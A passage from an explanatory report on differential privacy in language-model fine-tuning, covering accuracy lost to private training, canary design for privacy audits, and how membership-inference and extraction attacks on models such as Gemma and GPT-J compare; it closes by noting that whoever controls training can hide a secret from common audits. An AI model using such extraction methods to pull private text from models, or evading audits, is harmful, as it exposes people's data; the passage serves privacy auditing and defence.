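Private fine-tuning had a milder effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI. After fine-tuning without differential privacy, 37.7% of the model's claims on those AI topics were correct. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had not seen the articles, scored 32.9%, and the small difference between it and the ε = 8 model may be due to chance.

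Human raters found a larger gap. In the half of a 30-article sample where both models had done better on the automatic check, the source article supported 54% of the claims made by the model trained without privacy and 32% of those made by the model trained at ε = 16. The private models often wrote something false in place of what they had failed to learn. Their predictions were also less certain, with the probability spread over more possible next tokens.

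Perplexity does not always reflect this loss of factual knowledge. The private GPT-J at ε = 16 often predicted the text of the science articles better than the model without privacy, yet made fewer correct claims about the same topics. Stock and colleagues' private GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 45, compared with 38 without privacy, but this seemingly modest difference does not measure how many facts the private model failed to learn.

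The accuracy lost to private training also varies between models. In Noor and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 1B classified news topics with 78% accuracy at ε = 5, compared with 91% with clipping alone. On the harder language inference task, its accuracy was 47% at ε = 5 and 81% with clipping alone. Developers who report that an attack found nothing should therefore also report how well the model still performs.

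### Stronger audits

A test may also find no leakage because its canaries or attacks were too weak. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on Enron emails with a noise multiplier of only 1/256 until it predicted unseen emails as well as a model trained without noise, so it had not learned less than usual.

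Each canary occurred once in the data and entered about five batches. Even counting only those five appearances, ρ is about 164,000, so the guarantee provides no useful protection. A good audit should therefore be able to find a leak.

The team tried five types of canary: strings of random tokens, real emails, templates filled with invented personal details, and two others from earlier research. None reached their threshold for concern, which corresponds to a membership test that detects 75% of the planted texts while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. Only a new type of canary crossed it, so an audit with any of the older types would have passed this model.

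The new canaries were emails that a Gemma model had written at high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. Such emails are unusual enough to affect training strongly, but similar enough to normal language for the model to learn them. Strings of random tokens were often too hard to memorize with the fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Writing the canaries requires no access to the private emails, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss.

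If the estimate is accurate, crossing the threshold implies a ρ of at least about 0.9. The accounting gives an upper bound of 164,000, so even with the best audit in this experiment, the true value could lie anywhere between the two.

Canary design also affects audits of image classifiers. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports lower bounds on ε several times as high as those from earlier canaries. The improvement was less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal.

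#### Membership tests and extraction

Mitchell and colleagues audited the private models using membership inference, but the texts that are easiest to detect this way are not always the easiest to extract. When they fine-tuned a larger Gemma model without noise, canaries generated at high temperature were the easiest to detect. In a separate test, the attacker received the first 50 tokens of a canary and had to supply the next ten. Canaries generated at moderate temperatures were the easiest to complete because the model was more likely to produce their wording.

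Noor and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their models trained without noise. In some of their runs, a recent membership test separated training items from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.96. But when they used its scores to predict which training items an attack would extract, the AUC was 0.544, close to chance. So a developer who wants to know whether phone numbers will leak has to test extraction directly.

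Results for the same model can also depend on the attack. At ε = 8, the strongest membership attack used by Marek and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.78 on data similar to the pretraining text, while a simpler attack had 0.55. In several settings, the stronger attack did better at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 8. A lower ε means more noise, which should not make a model leak more, so this is a further sign that part of the attack's success came from something other than the private training.

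Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, concluded that membership attacks help little in choosing a noise level for language data. They fine-tuned small parts of the language models GPT-2 and BERT to classify text, and found that the attacks depended on overfitting. Attacks that reconstructed text gave clearer results, but they used gradients that participants exchange during joint training. An attacker with only the finished model does not see those gradients.

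Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the same run that produces the released model, so that the audit covers the actual program and settings. This works only if the developer is honest, because Che and colleagues show that someone who controls training can hide a secret from commonly used audits.
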